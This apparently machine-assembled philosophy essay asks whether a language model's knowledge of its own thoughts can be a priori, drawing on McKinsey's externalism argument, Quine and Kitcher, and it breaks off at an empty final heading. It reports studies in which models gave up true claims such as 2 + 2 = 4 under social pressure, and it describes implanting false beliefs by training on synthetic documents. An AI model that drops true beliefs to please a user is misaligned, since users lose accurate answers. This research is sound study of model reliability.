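# Whether a trained neural network's self-knowledge can be a priori

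## The argument from self-knowledge to the world, and two senses of "a priori"

Philosophers of mind often use "self-knowledge" to mean knowledge of one's own present mental states, such as knowing that one is thinking about elm trees. It seems that one can know this just by thinking, whereas to learn whether a neighbour is thinking about elm trees, one has to ask him or watch what he does. Descartes believed that he could know the contents of his own thoughts while suspending judgement about everything outside them. Many philosophers since have called this kind of knowledge *a priori*, meaning roughly that one can get it without investigating the world.

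*Externalism* challenges that picture. It holds that what a thought is about, and so its content, depends partly on the thinker's environment. In 1991 the philosopher Michael McKinsey argued that externalism and a priori self-knowledge are incompatible, because if both were true, a person could absurdly establish that things such as water exist without investigating the world.

Philosophers developed these ideas for human beings, and a trained neural network, such as the language model behind a chatbot, is an odd test case for them. The network got its concepts and whatever logic it can use from data, which very probably included papers about McKinsey's argument. If the network knows anything about its own states, is any of that knowledge a priori? If so, does McKinsey's argument apply to the network too?

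### Twin Earth

Hilary Putnam devised the best-known argument for externalism in the 1970s. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (2013), a distant planet called Twin Earth is exactly like Earth except that it has no H2O. Its lakes and taps hold another compound, XYZ, which looks and tastes exactly like water. Oscar lives on Earth, his exact double, Twin Oscar, lives on Twin Earth, and neither knows any chemistry. (Human bodies consist mostly of H2O, so strictly the two could not be duplicates, but this doesn't affect the argument.) When Oscar says that water is scrumptious, he is talking about H2O, but when Twin Oscar makes the same sounds, he is talking about XYZ.

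According to a principle that goes back to Gottlob Frege, the meaning of a word determines what it refers to. The twins' words refer to different stuff, so the words differ in meaning. Since nothing inside the two men differs, something outside them must help determine what "water" means. Externalists extend this point from the word to the thought it expresses. They hold that Oscar and Twin Oscar think different things when each has the thought he would express as "water is wet".

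The outside factor can be social as well as chemical. Suppose that people on Twin Earth also apply the word "sofa" to broad, overstuffed armchairs. Then Twin Oscar's thoughts about what he calls sofas differ in content from Oscar's, even if he has never considered whether such an armchair counts. There are real cases too. British and American English swap the words "chicory" and "endive", so a Briton and an American who cannot tell the two plants apart may be alike in every relevant inner respect and still mean different plants by "chicory".

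Some philosophers reject the moral outright, and others qualify it by holding that thoughts also have a *narrow* content, which does not vary with the environment. David Chalmers, for instance, has described narrow content as a function that takes an environment and returns the ordinary content the concept would have there. McKinsey's problem arises for whatever content externalism is true of, but it does not seem to arise for narrow content.

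### McKinsey's form of the reductio

A *reductio ad absurdum* refutes a set of claims by deriving an absurdity from them. McKinsey states this one most clearly in *Externalism and Privileged Access are Inconsistent*, published more than a decade after the original paper. The argument involves three principles.

- *Privileged Access to Content.* Necessarily, anyone who is thinking that p is able, in principle, to find out a priori that he or she is thinking it.
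- *Semantic Externalism.* Many predicates of the form "is thinking that p" stand for *wide* properties. A property is wide if someone's having it logically implies that contingent things of some kind (things that might not have existed) exist outside that person.
- *Closure of apriority under logical implication*, or *closure* for short. Whoever can know P a priori can also know a priori whatever P logically implies.

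Suppose that Oscar is thinking that water is wet, and let E stand for whatever fact about the environment this thought requires. Then:

1. Oscar is able to know a priori that he is thinking that water is wet. (Privileged Access to Content)
2. From Oscar's thinking that water is wet, E follows logically. (Semantic Externalism)
3. So Oscar is able to know E a priori. (1 and 2, by closure)
4. But nobody can know E a priori, since E asserts or implies that certain contingent things exist outside Oscar.

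Lines 3 and 4 contradict each other, so Privileged Access to Content and Semantic Externalism cannot both be true. McKinsey regards closure as the argument's only premise, since the other two principles are the ones in question. He has also derived closure from two further principles that he thinks may be even more obviously correct.

McKinsey deliberately leaves E open. It might be the claim that water exists, that Oscar has encountered samples of water, or that members of his linguistic community have. Anthony Brueckner complained that this was vague. In *Forms of Externalism and Privileged Access*, McKinsey (2002) answered that the argument was meant to be general: whatever an externalist substitutes for E, no one could know it without empirical investigation, which is all the argument needs.

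Most critics have attacked line 2. They hold that a thought depends on the environment metaphysically, not logically. Water could not exist without H2O, but it took chemistry to discover this, and reflecting on the concept of water would not have revealed it. So someone can know a fact a priori without knowing a priori everything that the fact metaphysically requires. If Oscar's thought requires water only metaphysically, line 3 does not follow.

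McKinsey replies that the looser reading makes externalism trivial. He accepts Saul Kripke's claim that no human being could have existed without his or her actual parents. On that claim, even Oscar's belief that 2 + 2 = 4 metaphysically requires things outside Oscar, and no internalist ever meant to deny that. A language model is a cruder example, since nothing it does could happen without computers and the people who built them, whatever the subject of its output. Brueckner's side can answer that Twin Earth suggests a requirement specific to content, with thoughts about water requiring water, whereas parents are a condition of every human thought. This seems good enough as a reply to the charge of triviality, but the externalist must still explain what sort of necessity ties a concept to a substance if logic does not. McKinsey is scornful here. He grants that water has a hidden nature for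 chemists to discover, but concepts are abstract, and he finds it unintelligible that they should have hidden natures too.

McKinsey himself keeps externalism and gives up Privileged Access to Content. His evidence comes from ordinary names. Laura hears George say "disassemble" when he means "dissemble", and she exclaims "Incredible!" Karl remarks that Laura is thinking that George is inarticulate. Karl's remark cannot be true unless George exists. So if Laura could know a priori that she was having this thought, she could know a priori that George exists, which she plainly cannot. McKinsey replaces the principle with a more modest one, on which people have a priori access only to the properties that make a thought the very thought it is. He argues that these properties never logically imply anything about the external world. People therefore keep some a priori self-knowledge on his view,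 though less than Descartes would have wanted.

### Boghossian's form

Jessica Brown in 1995 and Paul Boghossian in 1997 defended a more demanding version, in which Oscar must know something about externalism as well as about himself.

1. If Oscar is thinking that water is wet, then E. (Oscar knows this a priori, by reflecting on Twin Earth.)
2. Oscar is thinking that water is wet. (He knows this a priori too, by self-knowledge.)
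3. So E. (He can now infer this, and the inference uses nothing that he did not know a priori.)

The weak point is the first premise, that reflection on Twin Earth shows nobody can think about water unless water exists. Tyler Burge, himself an externalist, described how a solitary thinker on a waterless planet might arrive at the concept by hypothesising the H2O molecule. Brown and Boghossian therefore weaken E so that it requires only that water, or a community with the concept of water, exists or once existed, and they make Oscar someone who has no opinions about chemistry. Even this weaker E is not something a person should be able to learn just by thinking. Critics reply that no one has shown that these are the only routes to the concept. Perhaps an isolated Oscar, ignorant of chemistry, could have a water thought that picked out no natural kind.

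Boghossian gave another argument for the first premise. He imagined Dry Earth, where people seem to see water everywhere but are seeing an illusion (a hologram, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version). Their word "water" expresses an empty concept, and empty concepts plausibly have a descriptive structure. The concept of a unicorn, for example, is something like *horse with a horn*, whereas most externalists think Oscar's concept of water has no such parts. Externalists who allow for an empty water concept would then have to say that the environment affects a concept's internal structure, which seems to be fixed in the head. If they instead say that no one can have the concept of water without water, they are asserting the first premise again, and it looks a priori. Some compatibilists (those who think that externalism and a priori self-knowledge can both be true) deny that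 structure is fixed in the head. Others accept both premises but deny that inferring E from them gives Oscar any warrant for E that he did not already need. They call this a failure of transmission of warrant.

McKinsey rejects the first premise, and he thinks the supporters and critics who read his argument as needing it are mistaken. If Laura is thinking that George is inarticulate, it follows logically that George exists. But that conditional is about Laura and George, and one cannot know it without knowing that both exist. Only the general principle is a priori: if one thing stands in a relation to another, the other exists.

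The two versions differ more for a machine than for Oscar. A network would have met the first premise of Boghossian's version in philosophers' writing, and one can ask how that affects the network's warrant for the premise. McKinsey's version does not depend on what the thinker has read about externalism.

If either version of the reductio works, it threatens the idea that Oscar has a *peculiar* way of knowing what he is thinking, one that differs in kind from how others find out. As Alex Byrne has pointed out, it does not threaten Oscar's authority, since he might still be better placed than anyone else to say what he is thinking.

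### Strict and wide senses of "a priori"

Oscar knows his thoughts by introspection. Whether that knowledge is a priori depends on whether introspection counts as experience, and philosophers use "a priori" in two senses.

In the strict sense of "a priori", introspection counts as experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priori Justification and Knowledge* describes the standard account, on which a priori justification is independent of all experience beyond what one needs to grasp the concepts involved. Anyone who understands "All vixens are female" can see that it is true, whereas judging "All vixens are cunning" takes some acquaintance with vixens. If "experience" covered only the five human senses, introspection would be a source of a priori justification, and so would echolocation for a creature that had it. The entry treats these results as strange and proposes counting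 introspection and the sense of one's own bodily position as experience.

McKinsey uses "a priori" in a wide sense. For him, a person knows something a priori if she can get to know it "just by thinking", without perception or empirical research, and he explicitly includes introspection as well as logic and mathematics. The reductio makes sense only on this reading. If "a priori" had its strict sense, the first line would be false simply because Oscar's knowledge that he is thinking about water rests on introspection, which is experience.

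The same reason applies to neural networks. Introspective knowledge is a priori for nobody in the strict sense, so its failure to be a priori in that sense would not distinguish them from people. Any interesting difference must concern either the wide sense or a few special judgments that may be a priori even in the strict sense. "I am here now" is the usual example. It is contingent, because the speaker might have been elsewhere or might never have existed, but whoever utters it can know that it is true, whatever experiences she is having or has had. "I am thinking" is perhaps another, since nobody can think it falsely.

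Neither sense of "a priori" requires infallibility. Kant may have been justified a priori in believing that every event has a cause, even though many physicists now think this is false. A mathematician who has worked carefully through a proof can lose her justification if she learns, empirically, that she has gone mad. So if a system sometimes errs about its own states, that would not show that its knowledge of them, when it has any, is empirical.

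### A language model that reports a thought

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called *weights*. Engineers run the network over an enormous amount of text. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every *token*, which may be only part of a word), and gradient descent adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next word more probable. Budding's *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) explains that the finished network's response to an input depends on these weights, not on rules in a database. One layer turns each word into a list of numbers, with similar lists for words of similar meaning, and a mechanism called attention lets the network use the earlier words relevant to predicting the next one. After this pretraining, developers usually train the model further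 on examples of instructions and answers, a step that *Epistemology in the Age of Large Language Models* (2025) associates with ChatGPT in 2022. They often add reinforcement learning, using people's ratings of the model's answers to adjust the weights.

After training, the weights are fixed, and new information reaches the model only through its input. The model writes by predicting a word, adding it to the text and predicting again. The user's question is usually part of a longer text that the user never sees. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) gives a simple example, a few lines that introduce a conversation between a person and a clever assistant and end just before the assistant speaks.

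Suppose a user has been chatting with such a model about rain and asks what it is thinking. The weights are frozen and the model has no search tool. It answers, "I am thinking that water is wet." Suppose also that the answer is true and that the model knows it. If this knowledge is a priori in the wide sense, and externalism holds for the model's thoughts as it does for Oscar's, McKinsey's argument applies unchanged, and the model can know E a priori. McKinsey proposed his candidates for E with only people in mind. The one about the linguistic community fits the model best, because a model trained on text is connected to water only through what people have written about it. The existence of such people, past or present, is as contingent as the existence of water.

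"Just by thinking" also has to be extended to cover a network, and the extension should depend on where the model's warrant (whatever makes a true belief knowledge) comes from. It would be too generous to include everything the model can get from its frozen weights and current computation without consulting a search engine, a camera or a document. A model that answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France consults none of these, and nobody would call geography a priori for that reason. Similarly, someone who remembers from school that Paris is the capital has done no research today, but her warrant came from her teachers, and memory has only preserved it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treats memory and testimony in this way, as channels that pass on whichever kind of justification they receive. The question about the model's report is therefore whether its warrant comes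 from the training text, as with Paris, or from the model's own present state.

The word "I" adds another complication. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, point out that when we talk about what a language model does, we might mean the underlying model or any of the many copies of it running at once. They hope this distinction doesn't matter for their purposes, but it might matter for "I am here now" if a single set of weights is running in several data centres.

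### Whether a network has anything to know

All of this requires the model to have states with content and to know at least some things. Both are assumptions from here on, and philosophers dispute them.

Budding makes a deliberately limited case that neural networks can have *tacit knowledge*, a notion she borrows from Martin Davies. It falls between explicit knowledge, where a system stores a fact as a statement and looks it up, and mere conformity to a rule, where a system behaves as the rule would predict, for whatever internal reason. For a system to have tacit knowledge, its inputs and outputs must be describable in terms of meaning, and a common internal cause must lie behind all the cases that are alike in meaning. Davies doubted that neural networks could qualify, because the same word produces a different pattern of activity in different contexts. Budding replies that in current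 models the patterns for similar inputs are close enough to be processed along similar paths.

Her main evidence is a 2022 experiment by Meng and colleagues, who located the part of a model that seemed to hold an association, such as the Eiffel Tower's being in Paris, and overwrote it with another city. The model's answers then changed for paraphrases of the original sentence as well as for the sentence itself, as one would expect if they all had a single internal cause, but not if the network had memorised each sentence separately. Budding calls the evidence preliminary. She also sets aside whether tacit knowledge is knowledge in the fuller sense that involves belief and justification, which is the sense McKinsey's argument uses. *Deflating Deflationism (2025)* goes a little further and defends ascribing beliefs and desires to language models, on the ground that having such states, unlike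 having conscious experiences, may require little.

Shanahan thinks talk of belief is out of place for a bare language model, because the model only predicts sequences of words and has no access to anything against which it could check them. Predicting that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" is different from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. He was writing about bare models and simple question-answering systems, and he does not deny that a system built around a language model could one day be properly described as having beliefs. His objection is weaker against systems that can look things up and test what they say. But the model in the running example has no tools, so the objection applies to it in full. For anyone who accepts the objection, everything said about that model's self-knowledge is conditional on the model having beliefs at all.

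A different doubt is whether language models can reason. In *Why ChatGPT doesn't think*, Stoljar and Zhang (2024) argue that thinkers are by nature rational, that ChatGPT would not be rational if it thought, and that it therefore does not think. Gottlieb and colleagues object that to be irrational is to draw bad inferences, and anyone who draws bad inferences is thinking. They suspect instead that language models, if they think at all, move from one thought to the next only by association. Models' ability to write code and play chess does not persuade them otherwise, because a task can involve inference without the system as a whole inferring anything, as happens in human vision. If they are right, the reductio would fail at its last step. A purely associative thinker might produce "water exists" right after the premises without having deduced it, so closure, which assumes that a thinker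 can deduce, would fail for such a system.

A search found no published work that asks directly whether a trained network can itself know anything a priori. Guidance has to come from views that philosophers developed about human knowledge, and four of them lead to different verdicts on the model's report. One holds that whatever a system learned from data is empirical. Another compares training to a human upbringing, which supplies the concepts needed to consider a claim but does not justify the claim. A nativist would compare training to evolution and count as innate whatever training has built into the network by the time the weights are frozen. Some philosophers doubt that the distinction between a priori and empirical knowledge is a deep one, for people or for machines.

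## The view that everything learned from data is empirical

A language model starts training with random weights and knows nothing. By the end of training, it can discuss water, do sums and report what it is thinking. Since it received only data in between, one might conclude that everything it knows is empirical, including whatever it knows about itself.

Nobody's introspective knowledge is a priori in the strict sense, so the view is interesting only if "a priori" is meant in the wide sense. Its supporters have to show that a model with no search engine or camera still draws on an investigation of the world, namely its training.

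### The argument from origin

Nobody seems to have published this argument in full for self-knowledge. The version here combines researchers' claims about training with philosophers' definition of the a priori.

1. Gradient descent on data fixed every weight in the network.
2. Once the weights are frozen, what the model believes depends only on the weights and the current input.
3. So every belief it has comes from the training data, the current input or both.
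4. Training data and input are the network's experience, its only contact with the world.
5. A belief that comes from experience is not independent of experience, so it is empirical.
6. So none of the model's beliefs about itself is a priori.

Recent work on language models supports the first half. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) describes a model as inductively inferred from the particular cases in its training data, and the trained model as a vast collection of probabilistic laws linking sequences of words to the words likely to follow. *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025) holds that all of a model's knowledge consists of statistical associations between tokens. If so, the model learned "either it is raining or it isn't" in the same way as "Paris is the capital of France".

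Line 1 is not quite true, because engineers choose the network's architecture and training only adjusts weights that began at random values. Some philosophers think that built-in biases of this kind count against empiricism. King (2024), in *Large Language Models and the Rationalist-Empiricist Debate*, replies that empiricists have long accepted innate machinery for learning, and quotes the philosopher W. V. Quine's remark that the behaviourist was "knowingly and cheerfully up to his neck in innate apparatus". A disposition to learn is also not a belief, since an untrained network has an architecture but outputs gibberish, and it would be odd to credit it with knowledge. The weaker claim that the network had no beliefs before it had data is therefore enough for the argument.

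Text also counts as "experience" only loosely, since reading about rain is more like hearing testimony about it than feeling it. But what one learns from testimony about the weather is empirical too, so this matters less than it may seem. The doubtful step is line 5, and two arguments about human knowledge might support it.

### Quine on revising logic

One objection to line 5 is that logic and mathematics are exceptions. A person may learn them through experience, but experience does not seem to be what makes them reasonable to believe. Quine denied that there were any exceptions. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951) he compared knowledge to a fabric that touches experience only along its edges. The belief that there are brick houses on Elm Street lies near the edge, and a walk down the street could overturn it. Theoretical physics and logic lie further in. When an experience conflicts with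 people's beliefs, they have to change some of them, but they can choose which, and they usually disturb as little as possible. They rarely change logic, because so much else depends on it.

Quine thought that this was the only reason logic looks certain. Some people had proposed giving up the law of excluded middle (that either a statement or its negation is true) to simplify quantum mechanics. He saw no difference in principle between that change and the change from Ptolemy's astronomy to Kepler's.

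Teixeira (2018), in *How Not to Reject the A Priori*, points out that concluding from this that nothing is a priori requires two premises. The first is that no belief is immune to revision, and the second is that a priori justification would make a belief immune. Both are open to doubt. Hilary Putnam's candidate for an unrevisable belief was that not every statement is both true and false. Rejecting it would mean accepting every statement along with its negation, which no rational person could do. Quine's own picture also seems to need some principle of non-contradiction, because otherwise nothing would count as a conflict with experience.

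Teixeira also rejects the other premise, and the case against Quine is stronger here. A mathematician who learns that she has gone mad loses her justification for a theorem, but that justification was a priori while she had it. Bergström even argues in *Quine and the a priori* that a priori justification is consistent with Quine's philosophy.

Quine has a better argument for line 5 than revisability. He regarded the whole conceptual scheme of science as a tool for predicting future experience from past experience. On that account, experience justifies logic in the same way as physics, because both belong to a system that predicts well. Applied to a language model, this is almost a literal description of training, which keeps whatever helps to predict the next word. But Quine was describing people, so if he is right, human logic is empirical too, and learning logic from data does not set a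 network apart.

### Which beliefs language models protect

Quine's picture suggests that when observations conflict with what a believer believes, it should protect its central beliefs and give up peripheral ones. In *Epistemology of Language Models*, Kim and Thorne (2024) tested whether language models do this. They built 1,709 test items, each setting a general scientific fact against an observation. For example, young amphibians live in water, but somebody reports one living on land.

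In one task, the model had to explain the observation by denying the general fact or by citing a special circumstance, such as food or shelter on land. In another, it had to choose whether to revise the general fact or a background assumption, such as that the observer had made no mistake. In the last, it wrote its own conclusion. The table gives the percentage of answers that appealed to something peripheral instead of giving up the general fact.

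| Model | Choosing what to revise | Choosing an explanation | Writing a conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 15.6 | 79.5 | 32.5 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 23.2 | 83.7 | 15.0 |
| Phi-2 | 62.0 | 90.9 | 17.0 |
| Llama2-13b-chat | 42.8 | 64.3 | 38.4 |
| Llama2-7b-chat | 47.6 | 62.1 | 51.8 |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 7.1 | 83.1 | 9.9 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 34.2 | 81.0 | 10.5 |
| Flan-T5-Large | 48.9 | 66.2 | 12.5 |
| Flan-T5-Base | 81.3 | 61.0 | 6.0 |

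All nine models usually kept the general fact when choosing an explanation, but most did not when choosing what to revise. Given a report of a kidney outside the abdomen, GPT-4 chose to give up the claim that the kidney is in the abdomen. Ten people also took part, five on each task. Of the five who did the revision task, three kept the general fact more than half the time, and all five kept it more often than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did. In a separate test, Kim and Thorne trained the older model GPT-2 on false statements and found that it gave up general facts about as readily as more specific ones.

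These results are dated, since developers have replaced all of these models several times. They also have limited bearing on Quine's view. Kim and Thorne did not test logic, because they left out definitions, tautologies and sentences that were more logical than scientific. Some of the revisions were also reasonable. For example, someone who believes that sharks live in oceans and then hears of one in a freshwater lake should probably qualify the belief.

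In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) came closer to finding a protected centre. They implanted false beliefs in the model Llama 3.3 70B by training it on tens of thousands of synthetic documents. After training on documents in which bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, the model used the wrong temperature in related tasks. Most of the implanted beliefs survived a debate with another model that opposed them. Beliefs that contradicted basic science were more brittle. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) adds that models give up beliefs that depend on a prompt more easily when challenged than beliefs implanted by this kind of training.

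In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tried to talk models out of 2 + 2 = 4, as well as the roundness of the Earth, evolution, the Moon landings and Madrid's being the capital of Spain. They ran a twenty-turn script of social pressure and sceptical argument five times per claim on each of sixteen models, eight available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026. A model counted as giving way on a claim if it endorsed the falsehood or suspended judgement in any run. Every model gave way on at least one claim, though some of the newer ones resisted appeals to friendship that had worked on their predecessors.

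The newer models eventually changed their position in response to something very like the argument from origin. When the user pressed the point that their knowledge came from training, the models conceded that their confidence was merely "distributional weight", then withdrew the claim itself. That inference is bad whether or not the argument from origin is sound, because coming from training does not make a belief doubtful, any more than learning arithmetic at school makes arithmetic doubtful.

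Nor were these models revising arithmetic in Quine's sense. Sokol and colleagues deliberately offered no evidence against the claims, and they did not try the script on people, some of whom might also have said whatever would end the conversation. Firmer answers would not have supported the opposite view either, because how hard a belief is to dislodge is poor evidence of whether it is a priori. The belief about cakes is quite firm, and it plainly rests on the documents that implanted it.

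### Brewer on having a concept

In *Self-Knowledge and Externalism*, Bill Brewer (2000) holds that having a concept of the kind externalists discuss is an epistemological skill. To have the concept of water, a person must have knowledge of water that rests on picking it out demonstratively, as "that stuff". On his view, a person can think that water is wet only because she already knows through perception that there is water. Her knowledge of what she is thinking therefore presupposes empirical knowledge, and she could not first learn from it that water exists.

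Brewer was writing about people. A model trained on text alone has never perceived water and cannot point to any. If his requirement holds for models, the model lacks the concept of water, so it cannot think that water is wet, and its report that it is thinking so is false. The model would then have neither a priori nor empirical knowledge of its own thoughts about water, because it would have no such thoughts.

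A supporter who wants the model's self-knowledge to be real but empirical needs a weaker condition on acquiring a concept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that acquiring the concept of water might require some empirical knowledge, but not necessarily the ability to point to water. A text-trained model might meet this condition, since it was trained on a great deal of writing about water. The weaker condition is also more plausible for people, since someone who has only read about okapis can surely wonder whether they are shy. Ball (2007), in *Twin-Earth Externalism and Concept Possession*, distinguishes the claim that content depends on the environment from the further claim that nobody can have the concept of water without having interacted with water. An externalist can accept the first claim without the second.

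The weaker version has its own problem. Paul Boghossian and Christopher Peacocke allow that people need a "training period" to acquire a concept, after which they may use it to gain new knowledge without further inquiry. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Hawthorne objects that externalists cannot mark off this period so neatly, because in externalist thought experiments Oscar already has the concept of a sofa before anyone teaches him that no armchair is a sofa.

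Hawthorne's difficulty applies to a network too, even though its training stops on a certain date. Suppose the engineers saved a copy halfway through training. If the finished model has the concept of water, the halfway copy may well have had it too, and the remaining months of training added more facts about water. The end of training therefore does not mark where the model stopped acquiring the concept and started acquiring evidence.

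### Where a belief came from and what justifies it

Line 5 of the argument from origin moves from the claim that a belief needed experience to the claim that experience justifies it. Weatherson (2016), in *Analytic-Synthetic and A Priori-A Posteriori*, shows what is wrong with this step using the sentence "All tigers are tigers". Nobody could know it without some experience, since nobody could think about tigers without any. If that were enough to make it empirical, nothing would be a priori. The usual remedy is to distinguish experience that merely enables someone to consider a claim from experience that justifies it.

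In their introduction to *New Essays on the A Priori*, Boghossian and Peacocke recommend looking at how someone comes to know something. Suppose a diner recognises the cellist Yo-Yo Ma across a restaurant. She remembers a photograph of him, takes the face she sees to be an older version of the one in it, and so believes that this is Yo-Yo Ma. Her memory, her belief about the face and what she now sees cause that belief and together entitle her to it. The lessons in which she learned the word "cellist" are also part of the belief's history, but they give her no reason to think that this man is Yo-Yo Ma. Line 5 does not distinguish between the lessons and the photograph.

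The same argument would imply that people have no a priori knowledge, since children learn "and", "if" and "not" from the speech around them, and arithmetic mostly from teachers. King cites figures of about 10 million words a year for a child and around 300 billion tokens for a language model, but giving a child more lessons would not turn those lessons into evidence for logic.

A supporter can accept this and say that people have no a priori knowledge either. Papineau (2015) holds a similar view about philosophy, whose results he takes to be a posteriori, like scientific theories. The position is consistent, but it makes the facts about gradient descent irrelevant, since the network's knowledge would be empirical just because all knowledge is.

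### A separate faculty of reason

The best way to maintain that people and networks differ is to deny that they learn logic in the same way. On this reply, people get their concepts from experience, but they also have reason, which justifies their belief in logic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Laurence BonJour describes rational insight as an immediate grasp that a proposition must be true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priori and A Posteriori* attributes a related idea to Kant, that rational insight is connected to experience but does not arise immediately from it.

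A network seems to have no second source of this kind. Gradient descent trains it to predict the next word, whether the text is a valid proof, a popular fallacy or a bus timetable. It learns how people use "vixen" and learns to agree that all vixens are female from the same training signal.

This reply gets some support from Quine's point, which Weatherson mentions, that learning what the logical words mean is not enough to give anyone logic, because it takes logic to work out what follows from those meanings. Perhaps a child already has that ability when learning the words, whereas a network has to get it from the data as well. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly describes the trained model as a reliable transmission mechanism with some capacity for recognising patterns. On this view, the model's performance can be only as good as the knowledge in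 its training data, and it will reproduce any errors in the data.

Anyone who gives this reply can no longer rely on Quine, who allowed logic no separate source of justification. His argument, if it works, rules out a priori knowledge for people as well as networks, so it must fail if people have such knowledge through reason.

It is also unclear that reason is separate in the way the reply needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry recommends thinking of reason as the ordinary capacity people use when they see that a conclusion follows from its premises, not as an extra sense. Training might produce such a capacity, and objecting that it came from data would only repeat the argument from origin, this time about the capacity itself. The supporter has to show that networks lack the capacity, which depends on how they handle logic. Elijah Chudnoff thinks that rational intuitions have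 a distinctive conscious character, which might exclude networks if they are not conscious. But the obstacle would then be the lack of consciousness, not the origin of the weights.

An appeal to reason suits logic better than self-knowledge, because Oscar finds out that he is thinking about water by introspection, not by rational insight. Whatever the model does instead, it cannot have read the answer in its training data. It could learn there that Paris is the capital of France, because thousands of people had written so, but nobody had written that this model would now be thinking that water is wet. Training may have given the model only a habit of producing sentences like "I am thinking that water is wet" where a person would, in which case it does not know what it is thinking, a priori or otherwise. If the report does depend in the right way on the model's present state, the warrant for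 it comes at least partly from that state. A supporter could answer that training made such reports reliable. But training would then have given the model an ability to recognise its thoughts, much as a child's upbringing does, and that ability is not evidence that the model is having a particular thought now.

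## The view that training supplies only the concepts

Some philosophers hold that a person's knowledge of her own thoughts can be a priori even though she needed experience to acquire the concepts in them. If training plays the same role for a network as that experience does for a person, some of the network's knowledge of its own thoughts could be a priori too.

### What experience can do for a belief

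Philosophers who hold this view say that experience plays an *enabling* role when it supplies concepts and an *evidential* role when it supplies grounds for belief. Only the evidential role makes knowledge empirical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the enabling role should also cover experience through which people acquire intellectual skills, such as constructing proofs.

Boghossian and Peacocke allow experience a large enabling role, since grasping a concept may take "much experience, perhaps of a specific character". They describe someone who learns a logical truth by reading a proof. He has to see the lines on the page, and seeing them helps cause his belief, but his entitlement to the belief comes from the proof. His eyesight only gives him access to it. By contrast, what the diner sees when she recognises Yo-Yo Ma is part of her entitlement to her belief.

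David Chalmers thinks that these two roles leave something out. A pang of fear might set someone thinking about mathematics and so lead her to a theorem, though the fear neither taught her a concept nor gave her evidence. Experience can also justify a belief indirectly, without supplying a premise. Someone can judge, just by picturing it, that two marks nine inches apart would be further apart than an ant's front and back legs. She recalls no particular ant, but her past experience of ants is what makes the judgment reasonable. Chalmers therefore asks only whether experience helps to justify a belief or merely helps to cause it. (The ant comes from Timothy Williamson, who draws the more radical conclusion that the distinction between a priori and empirical knowledge is not a deep one.)

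Chalmers's version suits networks better, because training changes much besides a network's stock of concepts. Fine-tuning a model to be polite affects what it writes but justifies none of it. A harder case is a model that infers what it is thinking from the surrounding conversation, as people infer what a speaker is thinking. If the training text is what makes such inferences reasonable, then the resulting self-knowledge is empirical, even though no sentence in the text was about the model. Anyone who thinks a network has a priori self-knowledge needs an example that does not rely on such an inference.

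Casullo's *Articulating the A Priori–A Posteriori Distinction* summarises Carrie Jenkins's account of arithmetic, on which people learn arithmetical truths by examining their concepts. This gives them knowledge only if the concepts fit the world, and not by accident. The senses secure that fit. Jenkins concludes that arithmetical knowledge is empirical, but also a priori because it rests on no empirical evidence. A network's concepts presumably fit the world because the people who wrote its training text had experience of the world, so on her account training would do more than supply the concepts of arithmetic. This worry applies less to self-reports. Someone who judges that she is thinking about phlogiston, a substance chemists once thought burning things gave off, may be right even though the concept fits nothing.

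### Kitcher's definition

In the early 1980s Philip Kitcher proposed a definition that makes the idea of an enabling role more exact. He uses *life* to mean the whole sequence of a person's experiences up to a given time, including inner ones such as pain. A life is *sufficient for* a claim if it would give the person the concepts she needs to believe it. Mattey, in *A Priori Knowledge*, explains that Kitcher first considered a simpler proposal, on which a person knows something a priori if she could have known it given any sufficient life. This proposal wrongly counts a student's knowledge as a priori when she accepts a theorem about triangles on her teacher's word. She could have known the theorem given any sufficient life, but she actually knows it by testimony.

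Kitcher's final definition therefore concerns the process that produced the belief. A person knows p a priori if and only if she knows p and the process that produced her belief is an a priori warrant for it. A process is an a priori warrant for her belief if and only if, given any life that would have supplied the concepts in p:

- (a) a process of that type could have led her to believe p;
- (b) if it had, it would have warranted her in believing p;
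- (c) if it had, p would have been true.

The student's belief fails the test because in some lives the teacher would have misled her. In (a), "could" means "could with ordinary human mental powers", which Kitcher keeps the same in all these lives.

Kitcher wrote about people, but his definition can be adapted to networks by replacing lives with training corpora. A network then knows p a priori if it knows p through a process that would still have been available, and would still have produced a warranted, true belief, after training on any corpus rich enough to supply the concepts in p. "Paris is the capital of France" fails this test. In a world where Lyon was the capital, a corpus could supply the concepts but consistently name Paris as the capital, and a model that learned this would have a false belief.

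The adaptation needs two adjustments. First, the test has to cover different prompts as well as different corpora, because the input to a network in use is as much a part of its experience as the corpus. Second, it seems fairer to consider only corpora that also produce ordinary powers of judgment and inference. A network with random weights cannot reason at all, so if only its architecture stayed fixed, a corpus of weather reports might supply the concept of water without any ability to make judgments about one's own thoughts, and almost everything would then fail (a). Someone who thinks that learned logic is empirical will object, but Kitcher grants people their powers without asking how they got them, and this restriction grants a network no more than that.

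Kitcher counts inner experience as experience, so his test is stricter than McKinsey's "just by thinking". Knowing that one is in pain fails Kitcher's test, since the belief depends on a particular experience that some lives don't contain. But Kitcher thinks some self-knowledge passes. A person who is awake can know that she exists, and perhaps no experience would be inconsistent with her believing it.

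### "I am now thinking that water is wet"

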